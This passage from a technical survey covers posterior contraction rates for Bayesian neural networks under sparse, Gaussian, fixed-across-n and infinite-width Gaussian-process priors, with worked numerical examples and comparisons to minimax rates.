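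The drawback is that the rate benefits less from sparsity. If layer l has s_l active units and the layer below has k_l units in total, the rate contains the term s_l (k_l + 1)/n, multiplied by further factors. This term counts all the incoming weights of each active unit, including those from inactive units. With 1,000 units in the layer below, ten active units contribute 10,010 weights, and at n = 10,000 the term exceeds one. The term therefore grows in proportion to the total width rather than its logarithm, and the theorem provides little information about networks with many more weights than data.

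Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Preserving Shrinkage on Bayesian Neural Networks via the R2D2 Prior*, use a prior without a spike. It starts from R², the share of the variance that a linear model explains. A distribution on R² implies a total variance for a layer's weights, which the prior divides among them at random. The density of a single weight w rises without limit near zero, like 1/|w|^(1−2a), and falls off slowly for large values, like 1/|w|^(1+2b). The prior therefore shrinks small weights strongly towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. Chan and colleagues obtain the same rate formula as Sun, Song and Liang under nearly the same assumptions, and require the parameter a to shrink towards zero.

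In their simplest simulation, the data follow y = x³ plus noise of variance 9. With three layers, their network had a test error of 8.8, close to the noise variance, against 15.4 for a Gaussian prior and 49.9 for a spike-and-slab prior, both fitted by standard variational inference. Part of the gap is due to the fitting algorithm, however, since the same Gaussian prior gave errors between 15.4 and 116 depending on which of three algorithms computed the posterior.

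### The cost of searching over patterns

The most common objection to spike-and-slab priors is the computation they require. A network with two million weights, 100 of them active, has about 10^472 possible sets of active weights. An algorithm that samples from the posterior has to move between these sets, adding or removing weights as it goes. Lee and colleagues name this burden as the main limitation of their own spike-and-slab results.

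Continuous priors are the usual way to avoid searching over sparsity patterns, since they keep the number of weights fixed and allow gradient methods. But the contraction theorems for mixture priors require the narrow component's scale to be so close to zero that the continuous prior behaves like the discrete one. A weight that starts in the narrow component is then pulled very strongly towards zero, so the difficulty of searching over patterns returns. Practical versions give the narrow component a much larger scale, which the theorems do not cover. The results of Lee and colleagues also do not cover the popular horseshoe prior, which has a single continuous density with a sharp peak at zero.

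Sun, Song and Liang train the full network by stochastic gradient descent instead of sampling, with the log prior added to the objective. They then set to zero every weight more likely to come from the narrow Gaussian than from the wide one. In the experiment with 2,000 inputs, this removed every weight below about 0.0006 in absolute value. After briefly retraining the remaining weights, they repeat the whole procedure from ten random starting points and keep the network with the highest Bayesian evidence, an approximate measure of how much posterior probability surrounds the solution. Across 100 runs, the logarithm of the evidence accounted for 80% of the variation in test error.

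The method is fast enough for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Sun and colleagues kept about 20% of the weights of a 20-layer network and reached 92.3% accuracy. Dynamic pruning reached 92.2% with the same share of weights, and the difference is within the variation between runs. Their proof that the shortcut finds the right connections applies more narrowly, because it assumes that training reaches the dominant peak of the posterior and has an error term of order r⁴/n. For n = 10,000, this term is small only when r is well below 10, and it is 10,000 at r = 100.

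Sun, Xiong and Liang address the assumption about the dominant peak. Small networks tend to get stuck in poor solutions during training, whereas over-parameterised ones usually reach zero training error. Prior annealing, their method, therefore starts with a large dense network and introduces the sparse prior gradually. They prove that it converges to the global optimum in the limit, which no one can guarantee for direct sampling under the mixture prior. The theorem does not bound the running time, though, so it answers the objection less fully in practice than in principle.

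## Fully connected networks with Gaussian weights

Most people who fit Bayesian neural networks don't search over sparsity patterns. They give every weight an independent Gaussian prior, keep all the weights active and explore the posterior with a gradient-based algorithm. Nobody had proved a near-minimax rate for this standard choice until Kong and Kim did so in a 2024 preprint, published in 2025. The obstacle was the size of the weights in the networks that approximate f0 well.

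### Why the usual prior had no rate theorem

To check the prior mass condition, one finds a network close to f0 and shows that the prior gives enough probability to its neighbourhood. Schmidt-Hieber's approximation, on which the sparse theorems rely, is a poor starting point for a Gaussian prior. It reaches an error of order M^(−2β) using layers about M^(2d) units wide, where M sets the size of the network, and almost all the weights are zero. With two inputs and M = 10, ignoring constants, each layer has 10,000 units and 100 million possible connections to the next, but only about 33,000 weights in the whole network are active. A Gaussian prior has no spike at zero, so every inactive weight would count toward the limit on the number of weights.

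Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer showed in 2021 that the zeros are unnecessary. Their fully connected networks reach the same error with layers about M^d units wide, which in the example means 100 units and 10,000 weights per layer, all in use. The drawback is that some weights may be as large as M², and M has to grow with n.

A standard Gaussian density at w is proportional to exp(−w²/2), so a weight of size w adds w²/2 to the negative log of the prior probability. With one input, β = 1 and n = 1,000,000, M² is n^(1/3) = 100, and a single weight of that size adds 5,000. The total allowed for the entire network, n εₙ², is also n^(1/3) = 100 before logarithmic factors. The contribution of that one weight grows like n^(2/3) and the total allowed like n^(1/3), so no power of log n can make up the difference.

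Under a Cauchy prior the same weight adds only about 10. Earlier rate theorems for dense networks therefore used heavy-tailed priors, or uniform priors on a range that widens with n. Kong and Kim regard both as awkward in practice, because gradients take a lot of computation under heavy-tailed priors and nobody knows how wide the uniform range should be for a given data set.

### Spreading large weights over many layers

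Kong and Kim prove that the large weights are unnecessary. For every smoothness β and every sufficiently large M, some fully connected network with about log M hidden layers, each about M^d units wide, comes within a constant times M^(−2β) of f0 at every input. None of its weights exceeds a constant that does not depend on M.

Their construction follows Kohler and Langer's. Like Schmidt-Hieber's, it uses Taylor polynomials on a grid, here one of M^(2d) cubes with sides of order 1/M². To compute the right polynomial, the network must identify the cube containing the input. This requires a step function, which ReLU units can only approximate with a steep slope, so the output can be badly wrong in a thin strip along the edges of each cube. The construction therefore multiplies the output by a pyramid-shaped function that equals 1 at the centre of the cube and 0 at its edges, then adds up 2^d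 such networks on grids shifted relative to each other. The pyramids sum to exactly 1 at every point, so an input near an edge in one grid gets its value almost entirely from the others.

Steep slopes call for large weights, and the new step is to spread them out. For any positive ζ, the ReLU satisfies

max(ζt, 0) = ζ max(t, 0).

One can therefore multiply the weights of one layer by ζ, divide those of a later layer by ζ, and adjust the constants in between without changing the function. For example, if the first layer contains a weight of 1,024, dividing that layer's weights by 1,024 and doubling the weights in each of the next ten layers reduces the large weight to 1 and gives the same output. Since the number of layers grows like log M, constant factors in each layer can together replace any fixed power of M. The same rescaling works for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs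 by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The theorem covers both activations, but not sigmoid or tanh, for which the identity fails.

### The condition on the prior and the rate

With bounded weights, the condition on the prior is that for every bound κ there is a δ > 0, independent of network size, such that the joint prior density of the T weights is at least δ^T wherever all of them lie between −κ and κ. Independent standard Gaussians satisfy this with δ = exp(−κ²/2)/√(2π). At κ = 2, δ is about 0.054, so each weight adds at most about 2.9 to the negative log density.

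Independent Laplace priors also meet the condition, as do correlated Gaussians whose variance in every direction stays within fixed limits, and most priors that put a further distribution on the variances. A uniform prior on [−1, 1] does not, because its density is zero outside that interval and the approximating network may have larger weights. Gaussian priors with variance inversely proportional to the width, the scaling used to obtain the infinite-width limit, also fail because no single δ works at every width.

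The network in the theorem has about log n hidden layers, each with about n^(d/(2(2β+d))) units, and Kong and Kim clip its output at a known bound on f0. The ordinary posterior then contracts around f0 at the rate

n^(−β/(2β+d)) (log n)^γ for any γ above 2.

The noise variance can be unknown, and its posterior contracts at the same rate. A parallel theorem gives this rate for the class probabilities in binary classification.

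The proof checks the three conditions for a contraction rate. The number of weights is of order n^(d/(2β+d)) log n. As in the sparse theorem, the precision each weight needs adds a term of order (log n)², so the prior mass condition alone would allow γ = 3/2. The covering condition requires a larger γ. The logarithm of the number of balls needed to cover the clipped networks is of order n^(d/(2β+d)) (log n)⁴, and setting this equal to n εₙ² gives the borderline value γ = 2.

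The covering bound depends on the number of weights and layers but not on how large the weights are. The sieve can therefore contain every clipped network of the chosen shape, and it excludes only extremely large noise variances. As a result, the proof needs a lower bound on the density of the weights but no upper bound on its tails.

The rate applies to new inputs as well as the training inputs. A separate inequality shows that, with probability close to one, every network in the class satisfies

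E(f(X) − f0(X))² ≤ 2 ‖f − f0‖ₙ² + εₙ².

A small error at the training inputs thus guarantees a small test error. The inequality holds for all networks at once only because the class is small relative to n, which is the usual reason a model with few parameters generalises.

*Operator-Split Bayesian Learning for Elliptic PDEs with Unequal Interior and Boundary Data* (2026) builds on the theorem. For equations that describe steady states, it treats measurements inside a region and on its boundary as Bayesian regression problems, without assuming sparsity.

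### Fewer weights than data points

The number of weights is about

T ≈ n^(d/(2β+d)) log n.

The exponent is below one, so for every β and d, T is smaller than n once n is large enough. With d = 10, β = 2, n = 1,000,000 and all constants set to one, T is about 270,000, or roughly one weight for every four data points.

For rougher functions, T falls below n only at a larger sample size. With β = 1, the same formula gives about 1.4 million weights for a million data points, and T does not fall below n until n reaches around 24 million. The theorem still gives no useful guarantee for over-parameterised networks, because the weight budget gives no meaningful bound once a network has more weights than data points.

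The logarithmic factor greatly increases the sample size needed for an informative bound. For β = 2 and d = 10, the power of n in the rate is 0.14 at a million data points, but (log n)² is 191, so the bound is about 27. It drops below one only beyond 10^24 data points. The posterior may well do far better than the bound, since the proof isn't optimised to reduce the logarithmic factor.

Making the network wider than the theorem prescribes does not help. In Sun, Song and Liang's sparse theorem, making the layers ten times as wide hardly changed the error term. In a fully connected network, it multiplies the number of weights by a hundred, and under a Gaussian prior each weight uses part of the budget even if its target is zero. The theorem for Gaussian weights therefore covers dense networks but not over-parameterised ones.

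### Functions built from small pieces

Like Lee, Lin and colleagues in the sparse case, Kong and Kim cover functions built in stages from components with few inputs. Each component can have its own smoothness β′ and number of inputs d′. The posterior contracts at the slowest of the components' rates n^(−β′/(2β′+d′)), up to the same logarithmic factor, so the rate no longer depends on the number of inputs to the whole function.

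Their example is a function of eight inputs. Three components take three, two and three of the inputs, with smoothness 5, 4 and 4 in some order, and a final component of smoothness 5 combines their results. The slowest rate, n^(−4/11), comes from a component with smoothness 4 and three inputs. Treating the whole function as an unstructured function of eight inputs with smoothness 4 would give n^(−1/4). At a million data points, ignoring logarithms and constants, the two rates are 0.007 and 0.03. Using the structure also reduces the network from about 14,000 weights to about 600.

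Each component must have smoothness at least 1 and a bounded slope. The bounded slope limits how much each stage can magnify errors from earlier stages. The resulting constant still grows exponentially with the number of stages, so the theorem is more useful for a few stages than for many.

### Learning the width from the data

So far the width depends on β, or on the pairs (β′, d′), which nobody knows in practice. Kong and Kim therefore put a prior on the width r, with probabilities proportional to

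exp(−(log n)⁵ r²).

The posterior then contracts at the same rates without knowledge of the smoothness or the structure, except that the exponent γ must now exceed 5/2 because of the (log n)⁵ in this prior.

The sieve condition requires the prior to make wide networks exponentially unlikely, and at realistic sample sizes the resulting penalty is extreme. At n = 10,000, (log n)⁵ is about 66,000, so a network of width 2 has a prior probability exp(−199,000) times that of a network of width 1. If the noise has a known variance of one, the wider network would have to reduce the mean squared error by about 40 to overcome this. A reduction of 1 would be enough only with about five million data points or more. The theorem still holds because it is asymptotic, but this prior is unsuitable for data sets of ordinary size.

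Computation is also harder, because the number of weights changes with the width. Kong and Kim suggest reversible-jump sampling, which can move between models of different dimension, or a large network with random indicators that switch units on and off. Using indicators brings back some of the search that the dense prior was meant to avoid.

### One prior for every sample size

All these priors change with the sample size n. An analyst who updates on 1,000 observations and then on another 1,000 should arrive at the same posterior as one who uses all 2,000 at once. But the first would choose the prior for n = 1,000 and the second for n = 2,000, so their posteriors may differ.

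Nguyen and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a single prior can be used for every sample size n, for networks with one hidden layer and true functions f0 of smoothness β at most 1. The prior draws a width k, then the weights of a network with k units, and neither step depends on n, β or the size of f0. Once the outputs are clipped, the fractional posterior contracts in root mean squared error at the rate (log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)).

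A fixed prior cannot be tuned to one level of accuracy, so it must give enough probability to good networks of every width at once. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this to two requirements. First, the probability of width k must be at least exp(−C k log(ek)) for some constant C. Probabilities of 2^(−k), a Poisson distribution shifted to start at one, and a power law such as k^(−2) all satisfy this, but probabilities proportional to exp(−k²) do not. Second, at each width, the weights must lie within δ of any suitable target with probability at least (δ/(ek))^(Ck), which allows a negative log-probability of order log(k/δ) per weight.

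The second requirement explains why the variance of the Gaussian output weights has to grow with the width. With one hidden layer, a large weight cannot be spread over later layers. The approximation theorem that Nguyen and colleagues use keeps the hidden weights below 1 but lets the output weights grow. Their condition allows a single output weight as large as k^((d+3)/(2d))/2. Under a standard Gaussian, that weight adds k^(1+3/d)/8 to the negative log probability, more than the limit for the whole network, which is of order k log k. They therefore give the output weights variance k^(3/d), which reduces this term to k/8.

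With three inputs and k = 100, the largest output weight is 50 and the allowance for the whole network is about 460, ignoring constants. This weight counts against the allowance by the following amounts under different priors.

| Prior on the output weights | Negative log density at 50 |
|---|---|
| Uniform on [−100, 100] | 5.3 |
| Cauchy | 9.0 |
| Gaussian with variance 100 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian with variance 1 | 1,251 |

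This proof requires the variance to grow, but Gaussian weights may not need it in every case. A unit with output weight 50 and a hidden weight of 1 computes the same function as one in which both weights are about 7.1. Under standard Gaussian priors, the second version has a negative log density of about 50, ignoring constants, compared with 1,250 for the first. The condition does not take this rescaling into account, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as sufficient but not necessary.

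### Why the result is for a fractional posterior

Both requirements set lower limits on the prior and don't restrict the probability of very large networks. They are enough for a fractional posterior, which needs only the prior mass condition. The ordinary posterior also needs the sieve condition, which some of the permitted priors violate badly. For one input, β = 1 and n = 10,000, n εₙ² is about 95, so the total prior probability of networks outside the sieve can be at most about 10^(−41). Under a power law k^(−2), the probability of more than a million units is about 6 × 10^(−7). The shifted Poisson distribution has much thinner tails, but the theorem covers only the fractional posterior for that prior as well.

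A random width also allows networks with more weights than data points, and the fractional posterior contracts even if some of its probability falls on them. This result does not cover fixing such a width in advance. The proof gets the prior mass it needs from widths of order (n/log n)^(d/(2β+d)), and it would need another source of that mass if the prior were confined to far larger widths.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two functions of one input, |sin(2πx)| and its square root, with η = 0.9 and between 64 and 4,096 data points. With Gaussian weights and 4,096 points, the mean squared errors were 0.0041 and 0.0060. Uniform weights gave errors 15% to 20% higher. Between 2,048 and 4,096 points, the error for |sin(2πx)| fell like n^(−0.71), close to the theoretical n^(−0.67). For the square root it fell like n^(−0.75), faster than the theoretical n^(−0.5). The faster rate is expected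 because the minimax rate describes the worst function in the class, and the square root is rough only at isolated points.

Computation limited the width to 64 units, or 192 weights, so only the two smallest sample sizes provide evidence about over-parameterised networks. In all four fits that the paper displays, the 95% intervals missed the true value at the sharp notch in the middle.

Extending the result to the ordinary posterior would require some control of very large networks. The proof does not yet cover smoothness above 1, though this looks feasible because the approximation theorem extends to β below (d+3)/2. Deep networks would need a fixed prior on architectures and bounds that depend on depth and weight size, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that one cannot simply replace the width by the number of weights. They also do not establish how often the posterior's intervals contain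 the truth.

### Exact minimaxity and large signals

A result from April 2026 appears to point the other way. In *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Coulson and Wells (2026) prove that ReLU networks with Gaussian weights of fixed variance do not give minimax estimates. Their problem is much simpler than regression. The task is to estimate a vector θ of p ≥ 3 unknown means from a vector Y, which contains one observation of each mean with noise of variance one. Using Y itself as the estimate gives an expected squared error of p for every θ, and no method has a smaller worst-case expected error. An estimate is therefore minimax if its expected squared error never exceeds p.

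The prior for θ is the distribution of the p outputs of a random network at one fixed input. Coulson and Wells show that it is a mixture of normal distributions N(0, V), where all p outputs share the random variance V. The posterior mean is then Y multiplied by the average of V/(1+V) given the data, and this always shrinks Y towards zero. The shrinkage helps when θ is small, but it doesn't fade quickly enough when θ is large.

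The reason is the tail of the prior. Let D be the number of layers of weights, so that D = 2 means one hidden layer. The model's probability density for an observation at distance r from zero falls at least as fast as exp(−κ r^(2/D)) for some κ > 0. For large r, V is then typically of order r^(2−2/D), and shrinkage moves the estimate towards zero by a distance of order r^(2/D−1). Coulson and Wells prove that the expected error exceeds p once θ is large enough. Greater depth makes the tail heavier, so the problem starts at larger θ, while greater width changes only the constants. A heavy-tailed prior on V itself fixes the problem. With p ≥ 5 and a suitable choice of this prior, the estimate is minimax, and it is also admissible, meaning that no other estimate is at least as good for every θ and better for some.

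Exact minimaxity is much stricter than a near-minimax rate. It fails if the worst-case error exceeds p by any amount, whereas a rate ignores constant factors and, in these theorems, powers of log n. Here the excess is mild for deep networks. By the orders of magnitude above, the squared displacement is about r^(4/D−2), which stays bounded as r grows with one hidden layer and tends to zero with more. For D = 4 and an observation at distance 1,000, the network moves the estimate by about 0.03, ignoring constants.

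The rate theorems also do not cover the large signals that cause the trouble in the means problem, where θ can be arbitrarily large. Kong and Kim assume that f0 stays within a known bound and clip the network at that bound. Nguyen and colleagues consider functions bounded by a constant, though the prior need not depend on that constant. The rate theorems also let n grow, whereas Coulson and Wells keep a single observation of the vector and let the signal grow. A Gaussian prior can therefore miss exact minimaxity in their problem and still give a near-minimax rate in regression.

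## Networks of unlimited width and their Gaussian process limit

The rate theorems for Gaussian weights do not cover over-parameterised networks, because their proofs depend on the total number of weights. One way to avoid this dependence is to let the width tend to infinity and study the resulting distribution over functions. If the variance of the output weights is inversely proportional to the width, that distribution is a Gaussian process, and statisticians have known since 2008 how fast Gaussian process posteriors contract.

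A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its mean and kernel determine its distribution. The mean is zero throughout this section, and the kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The kernel controls how smooth the function is.

### From a wide network to a Gaussian process

Radford Neal derived the limit in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer. Write the network as

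f(x) = b₀ + Σⱼ bⱼ ψ(uⱼ(x)),

where uⱼ(x) is the weighted sum that enters unit j, including its constant. Every weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero. The constant b₀ has variance s₀², each of the k output weights has variance s²/k, and the variances of the hidden weights do not depend on k.

Apart from b₀, the output at x is a sum of k independent terms with the same distribution. Each term has mean zero, because bⱼ has mean zero and is independent of uⱼ. The covariance of one term between two inputs is (s²/k) E[ψ(u(x)) ψ(u(x′))]. Adding k of these cancels the k, so at every width the outputs have covariance

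K(x, x′) = s₀² + s² E[ψ(u(x)) ψ(u(x′))].

By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly normal as k grows, so the limit is a Gaussian process. For ReLU units the expectation equals σσ′(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π), where σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of u(x) and u(x′), and cos θ is their correlation.

According to *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Neal's version assumes a bounded activation function and output weights with a common finite variance of order 1/k. The argument therefore does not apply to Cauchy weights, which have infinite variance. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (De Araújo and Gonçalves, 2026) proves the limit under weaker assumptions than earlier work. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extends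 the limit to deep networks. Each layer's kernel then follows from the kernel of the layer below by the same formula, with (u(x), u(x′)) drawn from the lower layer's Gaussian process.

Without the factor 1/k, the variance of the output would grow without limit. Neither Nguyen and colleagues' theorem nor Kong and Kim's covers this scaling, so the results below concern a different prior from theirs, although both have Gaussian weights.

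### What happens to the posterior

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the posterior converges, as the prior does. The likelihood L depends on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs, and it is a bounded, continuous function of those outputs. The posterior average of any bounded, continuous quantity q is E[qL]/E[L], where both averages are over the prior. Since the prior converges, both averages converge, and so does their ratio.

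They checked this on a small data set with networks of three hidden layers. At each width they drew two million networks from the prior and kept each one with a probability proportional to its likelihood, which gives exact samples from the posterior. They kept about 3,200 networks at width 1 and 8,600 at width 1,000. The mean and covariance of these networks' outputs approached those of the Gaussian process as the width increased.

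The limiting posterior is easy to compute in regression. Let Kₙ be the matrix of kernel values between the n training inputs, and Kₓ the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. With noise of variance one, the posterior mean at x is

f̄(x) = Kₓᵀ (Kₙ + I)⁻¹ Y.

The formula contains no weights, and it is linear in the responses Y. The prior fixes the kernel, so the responses do not affect it. In this sense the network learns no features in the limit, because the hidden layers transform the inputs in the same way before and after training. Hron and colleagues show that in the limit each individual weight keeps its prior distribution, apart from the constant in the output layer. They caution that this reveals little about a network of any particular finite width.

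Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, study a prior in which all the weights leaving a hidden unit share one random variance. This makes those weights dependent, and also heavy-tailed if the variance has a heavy-tailed distribution. A few units can then remain important however wide the layer becomes, so the kernel remains random in the limit, and the outputs are normal given the kernel.

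Their main theorem shows that the posterior in this limit is again a mixture of normal distributions, with each possible kernel reweighted by how well it explains the responses. The kernel can therefore adapt to the data, which is impossible with independent Gaussian weights. The theorem requires the random kernel matrix to be invertible with probability one, and Apollonio and colleagues give conditions that ensure this, such as distinct inputs and a nonlinear activation. The theorem also takes the layer widths to infinity one at a time.

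All these theorems hold the data set fixed while the width grows, whereas posterior consistency concerns a growing number of data points, n. The theorems do not show how wide a network must be, for a given n, before the Gaussian process describes its posterior well. A contraction rate for the Gaussian process therefore applies to the infinitely wide network and does not automatically carry over to a network whose width grows with n.

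### How fast a Gaussian process posterior contracts

For a Gaussian process prior, a single function replaces the weight budget. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, define the concentration function

φ(ε) = inf{‖h‖²_H : ‖h − f0‖ < ε} − log P(‖W‖ < ε),

where W is a draw from the prior. H is its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions with a norm ‖h‖_H that is large for functions unlike typical draws. The infimum is the price of moving the prior's centre from zero to within ε of the truth. The other part, the small-ball term, measures how rarely a draw stays within ε of zero.

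The posterior contracts at the rate εₙ if φ(εₙ) ≤ n εₙ². Van der Vaart and van Zanten show that this inequality implies the prior mass, sieve and covering conditions, so the result holds for the ordinary posterior as well as fractional ones. The true function must lie in the support of the prior, meaning that functions in H come arbitrarily close to it. One of their theorems also covers priors that only approximate W, with an accuracy that improves with n. The approximation must itself be Gaussian, so the theorem does not cover finite networks, whose outputs are not Gaussian.

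The calculation can be done explicitly for a series prior. Let f be a function on the unit interval whose coefficients θⱼ in a basis of sines and cosines are normally distributed with mean zero and variance λⱼ = j^(−1−2α). A larger α gives smoother functions. Suppose the coefficients of the true function f0 satisfy Σⱼ j^(2β) θⱼ² ≤ 1, which means that f0 has smoothness β in an averaged sense.

The small-ball term is of order ε^(−1/α), and requiring it to be at most n ε² gives ε = n^(−α/(2α+1)). For the other term, keep the first J coefficients of f0 and drop the rest. The error is at most J^(−β). For α ≥ β, the squared norm in H, which is Σⱼ θⱼ²/λⱼ, is at most J^(2α+1−2β). Setting ε = J^(−β) and requiring this norm to be at most n ε² gives ε = n^(−β/(2α+1)). The slower of the two rates applies, so the posterior contracts at

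n^(−min(α, β)/(2α+1)).

This rate equals the minimax rate n^(−β/(2β+1)) only if α = β. For α = 2 and β = 1, it is n^(−1/5) and the minimax rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of 8 times.

Castillo (2008), in *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors*, showed that the slow rates are not an artefact of the proof. A small enough ball around the true function f0 has so little prior probability that its posterior probability tends to zero, by the argument behind the sieve condition. When α is at most β, the rate is exact up to constants for every such f0. When α exceeds β, it is exact up to a logarithmic factor for some functions in the class, but the posterior may contract faster for others.

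The form of the posterior mean explains this. In the idealised model that Castillo uses, the data are measurements of the coefficients with noise of variance 1/n, and the posterior mean multiplies the jth measurement by nλⱼ/(1 + nλⱼ). This factor is close to one for j well below n^(1/(2α+1)) and close to zero well above it. With α = 2 and n = 10,000, it is 0.98 for the third coefficient and 0.09 for the tenth, regardless of the data. The following table gives the results for β = 1 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

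| Prior smoothness α | Coefficients largely kept | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | n^(−1/4) | 0.10 |
| 1 | 22 | n^(−1/3) | 0.046 |
| 3/2 | 10 | n^(−1/4) | 0.10 |
| 2 | 6 | n^(−1/5) | 0.16 |
| 4 | 3 | n^(−1/9) | 0.36 |

The posterior keeps too much noise when α is too small and discards part of the signal when α is too large. It is still consistent in every row, because all the rates tend to zero.

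### The smoothness of an infinitely wide ReLU network

*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) determines α for networks with inputs on a sphere. For a ReLU network with random biases, H is a Sobolev space of order d/2 + 3/2, where d is the dimension of the sphere. This space contains the functions whose derivatives up to that order have a finite mean square. *Mind the spikes* (2023) gives the same order. On a circle, where d = 1, the prior variances of the coefficients fall like j^(−4), so the network's prior is the series prior with α = 3/2.

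Castillo's theorem then gives the rate n^(−min(3/2, β)/4) on the circle, up to constants. This matches the minimax rate at β = 3/2 and is slower than minimax for every other β. For β = 1 the rate is n^(−1/4), as in the table. For β = 3 it is n^(−3/8), compared with a minimax rate of n^(−3/7), because the rate stops improving once β exceeds 3/2.

The same calculation on a sphere of dimension d gives the rate n^(−min(3/2, β)/(3+d)). With d = 10, n = 10,000 and β = 1, the rate is 0.49, close to the minimax value of 0.46. With β = 5, it is 0.35, compared with a minimax value of 0.10. The prior is nearly optimal for rough functions in many dimensions, where no method does well, but far from optimal for smooth ones.

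Depth does not help, because H is the same space at every depth for ReLU and many other activations with a kink at zero, as Holzmüller and Schölpple prove. H is also the space of the Matérn kernel with parameter 3/2, a standard choice in spatial statistics. *Correspondence of NNGP Kernel and the Matérn Kernel* (2024) found that the NNGP and Matérn kernels can give closely matching predictions in practice, and recommends the Matérn kernel for applications because it is more flexible.

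With sigmoid, tanh and other infinitely smooth activations, the prior variance of the jth coefficient falls faster than any power of j. The number of coefficients that the posterior largely keeps then grows more slowly than any power of the number of observations, n. If the true function has limited smoothness, the worst-case error therefore also falls more slowly than any power of n, unless the analyst rescales the prior.

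An infinite number of weights therefore does not prevent consistency. The Gaussian process posterior generalises because it treats part of each response as noise. The identity matrix in the formula for f̄ represents the noise variance and keeps the posterior mean from passing through every response. Holzmüller and Schölpple point out that, when H is a Sobolev space, estimates that use these same kernels but overfit the data are inconsistent in fixed dimension.

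### Functions that no Gaussian process learns at the best rate

Kong and Kim's networks learn compositional functions, which combine simple pieces in stages, at a rate that depends only on the pieces. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022) prove in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions* that no mean-zero Gaussian process can match this rate, whatever its kernel. This includes infinitely wide networks with independent Gaussian weights, at any depth and for any choice of α.

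Their test class consists of the functions

f0(x) = h(g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)),

where h and the gᵢ are bounded functions of one variable with slopes at most 1. The minimax rate over this class is n^(−1/3) up to logarithmic factors, for any number of inputs. For a Gaussian process, the posterior cannot contract faster than n^(−(2+d)/(4+4d)). The exponent is 0.313 for three inputs and 0.273 for ten, and it approaches 1/4 as d grows. With one or two inputs the bound does not separate Gaussian processes from the best methods.

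The proof uses the linearity of the posterior mean. It divides the unit cube into m small cubes and places a pyramid-shaped bump in one of them. A single bump belongs to the class, with gᵢ(xᵢ) = |xᵢ − aᵢ| for a bump centred at a, and h(t) = max(c − t, 0) for a small constant c. The m possible bumps do not overlap. The Gaussian process's multipliers are fixed before the data are observed, so they are the same wherever the bump is.

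Suppose there are 1,000 possible bumps, n = 100,000, and the true bump has size 0.1, measured as a root mean square over the cube. Each measurement has noise of variance 1/n, so keeping all 1,000 gives a squared error of 0.01. Setting them all to zero loses the bump, which also gives a squared error of 0.01. The best compromise, multiplying every measurement by one half, gives 0.005. But the true bump stands out by about 32 standard errors, so a nonlinear method would pick it out, with a squared error of about 1/n = 0.00001.

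The lower bound comes from choosing the number of cubes so that the bumps have exactly this critical size. Giordano and colleagues then show that the posterior is no better than its mean, because it is a normal distribution centred on that mean. For some f0 in the class, at least about a quarter of the posterior probability lies beyond the bound. As a result, a credible set for the whole function is either much wider than necessary or likely to miss the truth.

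Some kernels do much worse than the general bound. For priors built on wavelets (localised waves), the rate is no faster than n^(−1/(2+d)) for some true functions that depend only on the sum of the inputs. Such a function is simple to describe, but it spreads over about n^(d/(2+d)) wavelet coefficients, each about as large as the noise. With ten inputs and a million data points, there are about 100,000 of these coefficients. Ignoring constants, the error is at least 0.32, compared with 0.023 from the general bound and 0.01 for the minimax rate.

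The general theorem is about powers of n, and its constant is about 10^(−6) for ten inputs, so it does not establish a gap at any realistic n. It also assumes uniformly distributed inputs in a continuous version of regression, though Giordano and colleagues expect the same for other input distributions. The theorem does not apply if the analyst first learns a transformation of the inputs from the data. It is not known whether every Gaussian process has a rate that worsens indefinitely with d, as wavelet priors do.

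### Rescaling and composing Gaussian processes

A common remedy for a prior with the wrong smoothness is to make the scale of the process random. The prior becomes W(Ax), where W is a very smooth process and A has its own prior. A large A compresses the function and makes it rougher, so the posterior can adapt the roughness to the data. According to the summary in *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (Agapiou, Castillo and Egels, 2026), Gaussian processes adapt to smoothness only with such rescaling or a similar device, and even then may fail on compositional functions. A prior with a random scale is not a Gaussian process, so the theorem of Giordano and colleagues does not directly apply to it.

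Castillo and Randrianarisoa (2024), in *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes*, give each input its own random scale. A scale near zero makes the function almost constant in that direction, which in effect removes the input. The scales have a horseshoe prior, which puts much of its probability near zero and has a heavy tail, so it can remove some inputs and keep others. If f0 depends on only d* of its d inputs, the posterior contracts at nearly the best rate for d* inputs, even though the prior does not specify which ones they are. If f0 depends on the sum of all its inputs, however, every input matters and none can be removed this way.

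Deep Gaussian processes feed the output of one Gaussian process into another, which makes the prior compositional. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber (2021) prove in *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* that such a prior contracts at nearly the minimax rate for compositional functions, whatever their structure and smoothness. The prior first draws a structure, which specifies the number of stages, the inputs to each piece and the smoothness of each piece. It then draws a Gaussian process for every piece, conditioned on staying bounded and close to a smooth function, because compositions of unrestricted Gaussian processes can vary wildly.

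The prior on structures is hard to use in practice. It multiplies the probability of each structure by exp(−Ψ), where Ψ includes the term exp(exp(D)) and D is one plus the number of inputs and intermediate functions. For five inputs feeding three intermediate functions, D = 9 and this term has about 3,500 digits. For the same inputs without composition, D = 6 and the term has 176 digits. The data can change the log-likelihood only by order n, so at any realistic sample size the posterior would favour the structure without composition. The theorem is correct but asymptotic, like the result for Kong and Kim's prior on the width.

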